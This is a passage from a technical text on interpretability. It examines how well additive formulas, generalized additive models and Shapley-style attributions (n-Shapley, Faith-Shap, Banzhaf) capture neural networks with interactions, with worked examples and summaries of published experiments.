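The same ambiguity affects networks during training. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, found that vision networks that predicted people's ratings about equally well often had attribution maps that agreed only weakly. But the ambiguity is easier to resolve for an explanation than for a network, because we can make a picture with $a$ but not $b$ and run the network on it, whereas the network's training data may contain no label for such a picture.

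Independent masks separate $a$ and $b$ within a single photograph, but they produce images unlike those the network was trained on. Matched fill-ins avoid such images, but they keep $a$ and $b$ together, so the ambiguity remains.

*Predicting Unseen Scientific Interactions* (Gijsen, Seiler and Ritter, 2026) studies a related problem in generative models that predict the results of combining treatments, such as pairs of drugs. Here the model itself has to extrapolate, because it has not seen the combination. The models produced interactions even in a simulator whose true effects were purely additive. For new combinations at the same distance from the training data, models recovered some interactions almost completely and others hardly at all, depending on whether the pattern in the training data continued.

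A model could have good overall accuracy despite these failures. An interaction is calculated by adding and subtracting four outputs, so errors of 0.1 in each can add up to an error of 0.4, yet the interaction often accounts for only a small part of the total variation. Errors in an explanation model's outputs can add up in the same way.

### Simplified transformers on new inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a simplified network behaves like the original on new kinds of input. They trained small transformers on strings of brackets such as ([]){}, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. The task was to predict a closing bracket, which requires finding the last bracket still open. Some test strings had arrangements of opening and closing brackets that occurred in training, others had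 new arrangements, and a third group had deeper nesting. The original networks were nearly perfect on new arrangements and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

An attention layer finds the open bracket by comparing lists of numbers called queries and keys. Friedman and colleagues simplified these lists by keeping only the directions that captured the most variation over 1,000 training strings. With four directions kept, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, its predictions often differed from the original's, which were still almost always right. Replacing each query and key with the nearest of a few typical ones produced a similar gap between familiar and new arrangements.

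Forcing the layer to attend only to the bracket with the highest score had the opposite effect. The simplified network closely matched the original on every test set except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. A simplified network can therefore make the original look either worse or better at handling new inputs than it is.

The second task was to predict the next character of computer code. Networks trained on Java were also tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go, and the simplified versions matched them less often on these new languages. The gap was larger for closing brackets and for names that had already appeared in the code. For repeated names, simplifying one attention component reduced agreement to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages. These figures cover only the characters that the original network predicted correctly. Deeper nesting in Java caused no clear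 gap, perhaps because ordinary code contains other clues to the right bracket.

Friedman and colleagues suggest two causes. The data used to fit the simplification may lack something that matters elsewhere, for example if some regions always occur together in it. Or the data may contain the relevant feature, but the simplification drops it because it accounts for little of the variation. The second cause applies to any regression that removes small terms. An interaction that contributes 1% of the variance on the fitting set may contribute much more when the inputs change.

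These simplifications altered one part of a network and left the rest running, unlike additive region models, so the percentages don't show how far the R-squared of a region formula would fall. A later study, *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026), also examines internal features, testing sparse autoencoders and transcoders (which use a dictionary of features to imitate a layer's computation) on two language models. Both kinds of explanation lost less faithfulness on text from a different period than on text from other domains or text designed to mislead.

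The paper also derives an upper limit on this loss from the change in the activations' second moments, which are averages of squares and products. We could therefore estimate the risk before testing the explanation, though a large limit means only that a large loss is possible.

Eshbaugh's test on house prices is still the closest test of an additive formula. The fit became much worse on the lowest incomes but not on the highest, so inputs outside the training range do not always make it less accurate.

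### Do unusual inputs need larger interactions?

A pairwise model would be especially unreliable on unusual inputs if networks processed them through higher-order interactions. Cheng, Chu and colleagues looked for this using artificial outliers in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy of Visual Concepts in DNNs* (2021). They added slight noise to 30 to 300 training pictures, gave them random labels, and trained ResNet-18 on them alongside the ordinary pictures. They then measured the interaction between two parts of a picture with different amounts of the rest visible, as Deng and colleagues later did.

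When more than 80% of the rest of the picture was visible, the interactions supported the assigned label more strongly for outliers than for ordinary pictures. This dependence on context is a sign of higher-order interactions. They are plausible here because no single part of a randomly labelled picture predicts its label, so the network has to recognise the whole picture.

However, the outliers in this experiment were training examples with wrong labels, so the result mainly concerns memorisation. A photograph from another hospital is different because it has a correct label and was not in the training set. The number of these interactions also depends on the task. In another of the 2021 experiments, networks that had to distinguish whole bird heads from partial ones had more of these interactions in nearly complete pictures than networks that only had to detect a head.

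Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples*, define an effect's order as the number of regions in its group. They averaged each AND and OR effect over the training inputs and over the test inputs. To measure similarity at each order, they took the smaller and the larger of each effect's two averages, then divided the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. If two effects average 3 and 1 in training but 2 and 2 in testing, the similarity is (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.6. In four networks for images and text, the similarity fell as the order rose.

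They also continued training until the networks overfitted, meaning that test error diverged from training error. Higher-order interactions appeared at this stage, but only on a minority of the training inputs, and many cancelled each other out.

Part of the fall in similarity could be noise, which is larger in the terms for many regions. Two imprecise averages differ even if the underlying effects are the same. Comparing the terms estimated from each half of the training inputs would show how much of the fall occurs without new data.

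In *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the interactions that carry over to test data are mostly of low order, while those that don't are mostly of medium order, with few of very low or very high order. Their image experiments used ten patches, which form 10 single regions, 252 groups of five and one group of ten, so random noise would also produce the largest total at medium orders. This fits their view that the interactions learned in overfitting are similar to noise on most inputs.

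All three studies come from Quanshi Zhang's group, and none measures the R-squared of a pairwise model on unusual inputs. They give a reason to expect a worse fit on those inputs, but don't estimate how much worse. A pairwise model may also fit ordinary test pictures poorly, because even if the higher-order interactions from training are absent in them, others may take their place.

### A test for shifted inputs

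We can check for both failures with a modest number of extra network runs.

1. Look at the network's outputs on the masked inputs before fitting anything. If many pictures of different objects receive the same few labels, the masks are affecting the network in their own right. Then repeat the fit with a second fill-in and compare the region effects.
2. Count how often each pair of regions or columns occurs in each of its four combinations. Where one combination is missing or rare, construct inputs that contain it and report the error on them separately, because they would hardly affect an overall R-squared.
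3. Keep the fitted coefficients fixed and test them on the shifted inputs. Report the mean squared error and the variance of the network's output along with R-squared. If every photograph has its own formula, test that formula on new kinds of masks, and separately check whether newly fitted formulas work as well on photographs from the new source.
4. Measure the network's accuracy on the shifted inputs separately. A formula can continue to match a network whose predictions have become wrong.
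5. Refit the same formula on half of the shifted inputs and test it on the other half. Then do the same with pairs added.

Refitting the model to the new inputs, first without the pair and then with it, shows why the original fit failed. Suppose the network computes $ab$ and we fitted $(a+b)/2$ to data in which the two regions always occurred together. On all four combinations of the regions, this formula has an R-squared of 0.33. Refitting the additive model raises it to 0.67, and adding the pair raises it to 1. Half of the squared error therefore came from coefficients that did not suit the new inputs, and half from the missing interaction. If R-squared stays low even with pairs, and more data do not help, the network's response to the new inputs probably involves higher-order interactions.

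## How does this differ from training a generalized additive model?

A generalized additive model (GAM) has the same formula as an additive explanation that covers many inputs, but it learns from the correct answers (the labels) instead of a network's outputs. People use a GAM to make predictions directly, so there may be no network to explain. An additive explanation has to match the network even where the network is wrong.

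With squared error and plenty of data, we can work out how far apart the two formulas are. Let $A[\cdot]$ be the best additive approximation of a quantity over the data. Least squares is linear in the quantity it approximates, so

$$A[F] - A[y] = A[F - y],$$

where $F$ is the network's output and $y$ is the label. The two formulas therefore differ by the additive part of the network's errors. This is why they differed in Eshbaugh's insurance example.

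### Fitting curves to labels

The classical way to fit a GAM is backfitting. We subtract all the curves except one from the labels, fit that curve to what remains, and move on to the next feature. We repeat this until the curves stop changing.

The repetition matters when features are correlated. In the earlier example of $X_1 + X_2$ with a correlation of 0.5, a line fitted to $X_1$ alone has a slope of 1.5. Fitting $X_2$ to the remainder gives a slope of 0.75. Refitting $X_1$ gives 1.125, refitting $X_2$ gives 0.94, and with more repetitions both slopes approach the correct value of 1.

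Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, used Californian house prices to measure how much skipping backfitting increases error. A weighted sum of small networks, each trained to predict the price from a single feature, had a mean squared error of 0.499 on test data. With backfitting, the error was 0.380.

A neural additive model also has one small network per feature, but trains them together on the error of their sum. It reached 0.388 in the same test. A GA2M adds functions of selected pairs of features, typically the pairs that most reduce the remaining error. Sparse interaction additive networks, which Enouen and Liu introduced in 2022, extend this to larger groups by detecting which features interact and then giving each group its own term.

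### Fitting the same formula to a network's outputs

Training a simple model on the outputs of a complex one is called distillation. In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (2018), Tan, Caruana and colleagues distilled networks with two hidden layers of 512 units into sums of curves, using either boosted trees or splines. (The paper is an early version of *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*.) These are the usual methods for fitting GAMs, and the only difference is that the target is the network's output instead of the observed label.

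One experiment shows why it matters whether an additive model is fitted to a network's outputs or to patients' outcomes. Before training a network on data from pneumonia patients, the researchers replaced some medical readings, such as the breathing rate, with a few broad categories. They then fitted the additive model to the network's outputs, using the original readings as inputs. Its curves had steps at the category boundaries, even though it was never given those boundaries. There would be no particular reason to expect steps there in curves fitted to the patients' outcomes.

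Distillation can also find behaviour that nobody intended. In a credit-scoring task, experts expected the network's output to rise or fall steadily with each of 16 features. The distilled curves matched their expectations for 15, but the curve for the months since the applicant last opened an account rose instead of falling. Tan and colleagues checked this by changing the feature directly, and the network's output rose for 70% of applicants. The curve was right on average but could not show that the other 30% were different.

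When Tan and colleagues added pairs to the formula for bike rentals, its root mean squared error fell from 0.98 to 0.60. This appears to be the error against the actual rentals. The network's own error was 0.38, so adding pairs closed a little under two thirds of the gap between the formula and the network. Without pairs, the formula had an error of 0.92 against the network's outputs, so most of its error on rentals came from failing to match the network.

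### Four ways to draw a feature's curve

Distillation is one way to get a curve for each feature from a network, and partial dependence is another. Partial dependence sets the feature to a chosen value in every row of the data and averages the network's outputs. Tan and colleagues also built curves from two methods that explain single predictions. One multiplies the feature's value by the network's derivative, and the other computes the Shapley value. They averaged each method's results over all rows with the same feature value.

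These methods handle interactions differently. Suppose $F = X_1X_2$, where both features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Partial dependence multiplies $x_1$ by the average of $X_2$, which is 0, so its curve is flat. The derivative method attributes the whole product to each feature. The Shapley value, with removed features filled in from other rows, attributes half of the product's difference from its mean to each feature. The distilled curve is the one obtained earlier with Hooker's rule.

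| Method | Curve for a feature with value $x$ | R-squared of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0 | 0 |
| Derivative times value, averaged | $0.5x^2$ | 0.40 |
| Shapley values, averaged | $0.25(x^2-1)$ | 0.55 |
| Distillation | $0.4(x^2-1)$ | 0.64 |

Distillation has the highest R-squared because it minimises the error that R-squared measures. But it relies on the correlation between the features, so its R-squared would drop to −0.89 if we made the features independent and kept the distilled formula. If we recomputed the curves on independent features, all four methods would give flat curves for this product.

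The differences varied a lot in size across real tabular datasets. The values below are root mean squared errors against the network's outputs, so they are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Bike rentals | Loan scores | Telescope events | Pneumonia | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation (splines) | 0.92 | 1.71 | 1.75 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Partial dependence | 0.94 | 3.85 | 3.17 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
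| Shapley values, averaged | 0.96 | 4.83 | 2.15 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Derivative times value, averaged | 1.20 | 5.93 | 2.93 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

For bike rentals, averaging removes a lot of information. Before averaging, the Shapley values for each row predicted the rentals with an error of 0.37, about the same as the network's, because they add up to the network's prediction for that row. Averaging them into curves raised the error to 1.02. Each row's own Shapley values can include the effects of interactions that no single set of curves can represent.

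### Training a GAM under random masks

In *INSTASHAP*, Enouen and Liu train a GAM on rows with some of their features removed. Let $f(x;S)$ be the network's average output when we keep the features in $S$ and use the matched fill-in for the rest. The GAM has a term $\phi_T$ for each group $T$ of up to $k$ features, and the objective is

$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[\Big(f(x;S) - \sum_{T \subseteq S,\ |T| \le k} \phi_T(x_T)\Big)^2\Big].$$

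At each step, we draw a row and a mask, compute the target, and add up only the terms whose features are all present. The masks follow the Shapley weighting, under which the probability of a mask that keeps $s$ of $d$ features is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\binom{d}{s}\, s\,(d-s)}.$$

We can compute a row's Shapley values in a single pass through the trained model by dividing each term equally among its features. Unlike an effect in FastSHAP, the effect $\phi_i$ depends only on feature $i$, so we can plot it as a curve.

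Ordinary GA2M training cannot distinguish $X_1 + X_2 + X_1X_2$ from $(X_1+1)(X_2+1) - 1$, as we saw with purification, but training with masks can. If the features are independent with mean 0, removing $X_2$ leaves an average output of $x_1$. The first set of terms predicts $x_1$, but the second predicts −1 because its only interaction disappears with $X_2$. The masked loss is therefore lower for the first set, and the model does not need purifying afterwards.

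Enouen and Liu also predicted hourly bike rentals from 13 features. An ordinary network left 6.6% of the variance unexplained, a GAM with only main effects left 17.4%, and a GAM with low-order interactions left 6.2%. The paper labels these figures R-squared, but they are normalised errors, and the corresponding R-squared values are 0.93, 0.83 and 0.94. These values measure how well the models predict rentals, not how closely the GAMs match the network.

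A second task was to predict which kind of tree covers a plot of land. The network was right for 80.4% of plots, the main-effects GAM for 72.4% and the low-order GAM for 82.2%. The two most important features, altitude and soil type, are correlated because some soils occur only at certain altitudes.

### Penalising interactions while the network learns

Instead of replacing a network or approximating it afterwards, we can train it to be nearly additive. Di Cecco's quadrilateral loss takes two rows, $x$ and $\tilde x$, and swaps their values of feature $i$ to make two new rows, $x^{(i)}$ and $\tilde x^{(i)}$. It then computes

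$$Q_i = f(x) - f(x^{(i)}) - f(\tilde x^{(i)}) + f(\tilde x).$$

For the airliner, when one picture keeps both regions and the other keeps neither, $Q_i$ is 7 − 4 − 2 + 1 = 2. The function is additive if $Q_i$ is zero for every feature and every pair of possible inputs. Training minimises the prediction error plus $\lambda$ times the average of $Q_i^2$.

Many networks are piecewise linear, so the second derivative with respect to two features is zero almost everywhere, even when the features interact strongly. A penalty on second derivatives would seem simpler than the quadrilateral, but it would largely miss these interactions. The quadrilateral compares distant points, so it captures the effect of the boundaries between linear pieces.

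On Californian house prices, a weak penalty ($\lambda = 0.1$) reduced the average $Q_i^2$ by 91%, while the mean squared error on test data rose only from 0.370 to 0.378. A penalty of 300 removed nearly all of the interaction but raised the error to 0.470. Most of the interaction in the original network was therefore unnecessary for accuracy. An explanation of the original network still has to include that interaction, because the penalised network is a different function.

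An interaction's original size was a poor predictor of whether it would survive the penalty. In one run, the interactions of latitude and longitude shrank by factors of more than 1,300, while those of average household occupancy, originally the smallest, shrank by a factor of 6. Over 20 runs on four tables, the rank correlation between the sizes of a feature's interaction before and after the penalty averaged 0.25.

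Di Cecco compared the methods on six tables. The last column gives the lowest error among four kinds of exactly additive model.

| Table | Rows | Ordinary network | Penalised network ($\lambda = 1$) | Best additive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Californian house prices | 20,433 | 0.282 | 0.328 | 0.338 |
| Abalone | 4,177 | 4.74 | 4.40 | 4.41 |
| Red wine | 1,599 | 0.534 | 0.448 | 0.412 |
| Concrete strength | 1,030 | 64.2 | 70.4 | 32.3 |
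| Daily bike rentals | 728 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.399 |
| Boston house prices | 506 | 9.90 | 10.65 | 12.13 |

The additive models did better on three tables, though the difference on abalone is well within the variation between runs. Choosing the best of four on the test data also inflates their scores. The result on the concrete data owes less to additivity than it seems to, because the winning model uses boosted trees and the neural additive model scored 80.1. Boosted trees with interactions might have done even better, but the comparison does not include them.

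Di Cecco writes that every additive method beat the ordinary network on three medical datasets of 303 to 768 patients each. In his own results, however, boosted trees had a higher error than the network on diabetes progression (0.332 against 0.320). The overall pattern is still plausible, because a network trained on so few patients can easily learn interactions that exist only by chance.

### Curves that depend on the subregion

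*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes another compromise, the conditionally additive local model (CALM). A feature can have several curves, and simple conditions on the other features determine which one applies. In a model of bike rentals, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am, the hour's effect adds 246 rentals to the prediction on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off.

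To find the conditions, the method trains boosted trees on the labels and measures how much each feature's effect on the trees' output varies between rows. It looks for splits, such as working day or not, that reduce this variation, and keeps a feature's splits only if they raise the R-squared against the boosted trees by at least 0.01. It then fits the curves to the labels. The boosted trees determine the conditions but not the shapes of the curves, so a CALM is a predictor rather than an explanation of the boosted trees.

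With two levels of splits, a curve can depend on two other features, so CALM can represent some three-way interactions that a GA2M cannot. In a synthetic example built around such an interaction, CALM had an R-squared of 0.99 and the GA2M had 0.71. For a smooth product of two features, the GA2M did slightly better (0.97 against 0.96) because CALM has to approximate the product in steps.

CALM beat a boosted-tree GAM on 11 of 24 real tables and tied on the other 13. Against the GA2M version of the same model, it won on one table, tied on 12 and lost on 11. CALM is easier to read than a GA2M because each feature has a single plot, but the plot can hide jumps in the prediction. In the bike model, the temperature curve changes between 6 and 7 am, so moving a row across that boundary changes the prediction by 36 to 334 rentals more than the hour curve shows.

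### Should an accurate GAM replace the network?

If a GAM predicts as well as a network, we could use the GAM instead of approximating the network. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 for using interpretable models in high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes, and Enouen and Liu see their bike-rental result as support for this. The best-known practical example is a GAM for pneumonia risk, which Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. It had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, because of how hospitals prioritised patients with asthma. A doctor can see this mistake in the GAM, but a network could have used the same pattern without anyone noticing.

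The argument for training a GAM directly is strong for tabular data. A low-order GAM often loses little accuracy, and its curves and surfaces describe its predictions exactly, while an explanation of a network always has some approximation error.

No GAM is yet available to replace a deep network for classifying photographs. It would have to use one formula for all pictures, and the single-patch GAM in the bird experiment was far less accurate than the ResNet. That is only one experiment, but for now the image classifiers that need explaining are networks.

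A GAM also does not explain a network just because the two are equally accurate. On the pneumonia data of Tan and colleagues, the network and its distilled formula ranked patients by risk equally well, but their logits typically differed by 0.35, which changes a patient's predicted odds of death by a factor of about 1.4.

Different additive models can agree closely. When Di Cecco fitted four kinds of additive model to the Californian house prices, their curves nearly coincided wherever there was plenty of data, so the best additive approximation of the prices is evidently well determined there. We can't infer from this agreement what a network with interactions has learned from the same data.

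We can calculate how much two accurate models may differ. If their mean squared errors on the labels are $e_1$ and $e_2$, the mean squared difference between their predictions lies between

$$(\sqrt{e_1} - \sqrt{e_2})^2 \quad\text{and}\quad (\sqrt{e_1} + \sqrt{e_2})^2 .$$

The bike-rental network and the low-order GAM have errors of 6.6% and 6.2% of the variance, so their predictions could differ by anywhere from almost nothing to 26% of the variance. For the network and the GAM with main effects only, the difference is at least 2.6% and could be as much as 45%. Comparing each GAM's predictions with the network's on the same test rows would give the actual difference.

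## What do Shapley values report when the additive model does not fit?

Shapley values look like the coefficients of an additive model, with one number for each region of the input. They always add up to the difference between the network's output on the whole input and its output with everything removed, even when an additive model fits badly. Enouen and Liu, in *A Detailed Survey of Machine Learning Interpretability through Feature Interactions*, trace them to 1953, when Lloyd Shapley worked out how to share the rewards of a joint project among the participants. Lundberg and Lee's SHAP method brought them into wide use for explaining networks in 2017.

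### Three ways to calculate them

We start with the empty picture and restore the regions one at a time. A region's Shapley value is the change in output when we restore it, averaged over all possible orders.

The three regions in $f = 2a + b + c + 2ab + 4abc$ can be added in six orders. Region $a$ adds 2 in the two orders where it comes first, 4 when only $b$ comes before it, 2 when only $c$ does, and 8 in the two orders where it comes last. Its Shapley value is the average, (2 + 2 + 4 + 2 + 8 + 8)/6 = 4.33. The same calculation gives 3.33 for $b$ and 2.33 for $c$. The three values sum to 10, the output for the whole picture, because the changes add up to 10 in every order.

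Shapley proved that only these values satisfy four axioms. The values must add up to the total (efficiency), and if a region always changes the output by the same amount, its value must be that amount (dummy). Relabelling the regions must not change any region's value (symmetry), and a region's value for the sum of two functions must equal the sum of its values for each function (additivity).

A quicker calculation uses the subset expansion, which has one term $w_T$ for each group of regions $T$. When we restore regions one at a time, a group's term enters the output when the last member of the group arrives. Each member is last equally often, so the members share the term equally:

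$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{w_T}{|T|}.$$

For $a$, this is 2 + 2/2 + 4/3 = 4.33.

Shapley values are also the solution to a regression. We fit an additive model that must match the network exactly on the empty and the whole input, and minimise the weighted squared error on all the other masks:

$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{0<|S|<d} \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}\Big(F(S) - F(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i\Big)^2 .$$

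With three regions, the six remaining masks have equal weights. When only $a$ is present, the output is 2, so the squared error is $(\phi_a - 2)^2$. When only $a$ is missing, the output is 2 instead of 10. Because the values must add up to 10, the squared error on that mask is $(\phi_a - 8)^2$. Minimizing the sum of these two errors on its own gives $\phi_a = 5$. The same calculation gives 4 for $b$ and 3 for $c$, for a total of 12. Requiring the values to add up to 10 lowers each by 2/3, to 4.33, 3.33 and 2.33.

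With more regions, the weights favour nearly empty and nearly complete pictures. For 50 regions, the masks that keep or remove just one region get 23% of the total weight. The masks that keep between 18 and 32 regions get 14%, although they include nearly all masks at density 1/2. SHAP's general-purpose algorithm, KernelSHAP, solves this regression on a sample of masks, because running the network on all of them is usually impossible.

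### Banzhaf values and the cost of an exact total

A Banzhaf value is a region's average effect when every mask of the other regions is equally likely. For the three-region function, the Banzhaf values are 4, 3 and 2, which match the slopes of the additive fit at density 1/2. In the subset expansion, each member of a group $T$ gets $w_T/2^{|T|-1}$. The triple's effect of 4 therefore adds 1 to each region's value, instead of the 4/3 it adds to each Shapley value, and the three values add up to 9 instead of 10. Banzhaf values therefore do not satisfy efficiency, but they satisfy the other three axioms.

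At mask density $p$, the average effect of region $a$ is $2 + 2p + 4p^2$. The Banzhaf value is this effect at density 1/2, which is 4. The Shapley value is the average of this effect over all densities from 0 to 1, which is 2 + 1 + 4/3 = 13/3, so it doesn't describe the region's effect at any particular density.

If we use Shapley values as a predictive formula anyway, the exact total has a price. The formula $4.33a + 3.33b + 2.33c$ is right about the empty and the whole picture, but it is too high on all six others:

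| Formula | Prediction for the whole picture (true output 10) | R-squared at density 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best additive fit | 7.5 | 0.81 |
| Shapley values | 10 | 0.35 |

### Different functions with the same values

Shapley values do not distinguish the function $a + b$ from $2ab$. Both functions equal 2 when both regions are present, and each region has a Shapley value of 1 in both. But a region always adds 1 in $a + b$, whereas in $2ab$ it adds 2 if the other region is present and nothing otherwise. An additive model's R-squared at density 1/2 is 1 for $a + b$ and 0.67 for $2ab$.

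Banzhaf values are no better here, since they are also 1 and 1 for both functions. But the regression that produces them has errors when fitted to $2ab$. Its best fit is $-0.5 + a + b$, which is off by 0.5 on every mask. The regression for Shapley values is also wrong when only one region is present, since it predicts 1 and the output is 0. A chart of the Shapley values omits these errors, even though KernelSHAP has already run the network on the masks needed to estimate them.

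Interactions can cancel a region's main effect. For example, the function $a + b - 2ab$ is 1 when exactly one of two regions is present. When both are present, each region's Shapley value is its main effect of 1 plus half the interaction of −2, which gives 0, the same value it would get if the network's output did not depend on it. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (*Explaining Explanations*, 2020) trained a network on this function and explained it with Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up derivatives along a path from the empty input to the actual one. The attributions were identical for the input with both features on and the input with both off. They then applied the same method to the attributions themselves to measure how much each feature affects the other's attribution, and found a negative interaction only when both features were on.

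Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, conclude that we cannot tell from the Shapley values of one input whether a model consists of main effects or complicated interactions. We can learn more from many inputs by plotting a column's Shapley values against its entries, with one point per row of the table. If age has a Shapley value of 2 for one 40-year-old customer and 5 for another, its Shapley value depends on more than age.

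If there is no such scatter in a set of rows, so that every column's Shapley value depends only on that column, the model is additive on those rows. Its output in each row is the sum of one curve per column. This check is rarely possible for photographs, because the same patch seldom appears in two of them.

### Shapley values with interaction terms

We can lose less information by giving pairs their own values. An older measure, the Shapley interaction index, gives each pair its own term plus half the term of each triple that contains it, a third of the term of each group of four that contains it, and so on. In the three-region function, the pair $a$, $b$ gets 2 + 4/2 = 4, and each of the other pairs gets 2. But if we add these values to the ordinary Shapley values, the total is 18, because we have counted the interactions twice.

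Bordt and von Luxburg correct this with $n$-Shapley values, which cover groups of up to $n$ regions and always sum to the right total. The largest groups keep their interaction index as their value, and the values of smaller groups change to compensate. For $n = 2$, each region's value is its Shapley value minus half the sum of the interaction indices of its pairs. Region $a$ gets 4.33 − (4 + 2)/2 = 1.33.

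| Term | $n = 1$ | $n = 2$ | $n = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4.33 | 1.33 | 2 |
| b | 3.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| c | 2.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| a, b | – | 4 | 2 |
| a, c | – | 2 | 0 |
| b, c | – | 2 | 0 |
| a, b, c | – | – | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The values for $n = 1$ are the ordinary Shapley values. When $n$ equals the number of regions, the values are the subset expansion, and we can reconstruct the output on every mask from them. For any smaller $n$, different functions can have the same values. The column for $n = 2$ shows interactions of 2 between $a$ and $c$ and between $b$ and $c$. Neither pair has a term in $f$, so both interactions come from the term for the triple.

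For a table, the values of the highest order form a generalized additive model (GAM) that includes every interaction. Bordt and von Luxburg use it to measure how much a model relies on interactions, by averaging the group sizes with weights proportional to the absolute effects. The terms for $n = 3$ give (4 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 4 × 3)/10 = 2 for our picture, while an additive model always scores 1. They compared four kinds of model on four small tables, including nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict from the most similar training rows. These classifiers had very high scores but tended to be less accurate than a GAM without interactions. We can still explain their predictions easily by listing the rows they used. A high score therefore shows that region effects are a poor summary of a model, but another kind of explanation may still be simple.

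These calculations use every mask, which limits them to about a dozen features. If masked features are replaced with content from other inputs, each mask also requires an average over many inputs. Bordt and von Luxburg tested the effect of sampling using a checkerboard function of $k$ features, whose only interaction involves all $k$. With too few samples, false lower-order effects appeared. They could estimate the interaction precisely for three features, but for seven, a reasonable number of samples was only enough to detect it reliably, not to measure its size precisely.

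### Faith-Shap

In *Faith-Shap* (2022), Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar instead extend the regression form. They keep the mask weights and the two exact constraints, and add a term for every pair, or for every group up to a chosen size. Once groups have their own values, the four axioms no longer determine a unique answer. Other interaction indices add further axioms, which Tsai and colleagues consider less intuitive. Tsai and colleagues instead require the values to come from a weighted regression on the network's outputs, and prove that only one weighting then satisfies the four axioms. With main effects only, this regression gives the ordinary Shapley values.

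For the three-region function, Faith-Shap with pairs gives the same numbers as the column for $n = 2$. Used as a predictive formula, these numbers have an R-squared of 0.96 at density 1/2, compared with 0.97 for the best pairwise fit. Requiring the terms to sum to the exact total reduces the fit much less here than it did with main effects alone, because the pairwise model has less error to redistribute.

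With larger interactions, Faith-Shap and $n$-Shapley values differ. Suppose the output is 1 when all of eight regions are present and 0 otherwise. The tables in Enouen and Liu's *INSTASHAP* give the share of this single interaction that each region and each pair receives:

| Method, with pairs | Each region | Each pair | Prediction with four regions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n$-Shapley | −3/8 | 1/7 | −0.64 |
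| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/12 | −0.17 |

Both formulas predict 1 for the whole picture. Faith-Shap is closer to the true output of 0 when four regions are kept, and its weighted error over all the masks is about half as large. But its R-squared at density 1/2 is −10.9, compared with 0.14 for the best pairwise fit. The output is 1 for only one mask in 256, the whole picture, so its variance is tiny. A pairwise formula that matches this mask has to make larger errors on others, so it can't also have the lowest error at density 1/2. The best pairwise fit avoids those errors by predicting only 0.14 for the whole picture.

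### When do Shapley values determine the function?

If a function has no interactions beyond order $n$, all these methods agree. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that $n$-Shapley values and Faith-Shap of order $n$ then recover the function's own terms exactly, provided that missing features are filled in with values from other inputs. If those values come only from inputs that match on the known features, the result also requires the features to be independent.

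Suppose a network could be any function in some class. In *INSTASHAP*, Enouen and Liu prove that Shapley values can answer every yes-or-no question about the network, such as whether its output ever falls as income rises, if and only if no function in the class has interactions. A second theorem extends this to Faith-Shap, which can answer every such question only if no function in the class has interactions larger than the groups of features Faith-Shap includes.

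Shapley values give more information when we compute them at more than one input. We start from an input, vary one feature at a time through all its possible values, and record how that feature's Shapley value changes, which gives one curve per feature. If the function has no interactions, these curves are its main effects, and adding them up recovers the whole function.

Two functions can have the same Shapley curves even when only one of them has an interaction. Suppose two features are independent with mean 0, and compare $x_1x_2$ with $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ at the input where both features are 1. If we change $x_1$ and keep $x_2$ at 1, the Shapley value of $x_1$ is $x_1/2$ in both functions. Likewise, if we change $x_2$ and keep $x_1$ at 1, the Shapley value of $x_2$ is $x_2/2$ in both. The curves add up to $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ for both functions, so we cannot tell from them whether the features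 interact.

The theorem's proof assumes that the class includes every function without interactions. Otherwise, the Shapley values might be enough to tell the functions apart. If the only candidates were $x_1x_2$ and zero, for example, a single nonzero value would identify the product. The reconstruction also ignores how changing one feature affects the other's Shapley value. Changing $x_1$ changes the Shapley value of $x_2$ for the product but not for the sum, which reveals the interaction. So the limitation applies to reading each feature's curve separately, as people usually do.

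### Does a matching GAM make Shapley values trustworthy?

Based on the theorem, Enouen and Liu recommend training a GAM on the same data as the network. If the GAM easily matches the network's accuracy or reproduces its predictions, the Shapley values can generally be trusted. If the GAM cannot match the accuracy, they advise being wary of the Shapley values.

Equally accurate models can make different predictions, so we consider the case most favorable to the advice, in which the GAM reproduces the network's output on every row of the data. Even then, correlated features cause a problem.

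Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ each be −1 or 1, with a correlation of $\rho$, and let the network's output be $X_1$. A GAM with a single curve matches it perfectly. But *INSTASHAP* defines interactions with the matched fill-in, and when we know only $x_2$, the average output is $\rho x_2$. The decomposition therefore has a main effect of $\rho x_2$ for the second feature and an interaction of $-\rho x_2$ to cancel it. Splitting the interaction equally gives

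$$\phi_1 = x_1 - \frac{\rho}{2}x_2, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{\rho}{2}x_2 .$$

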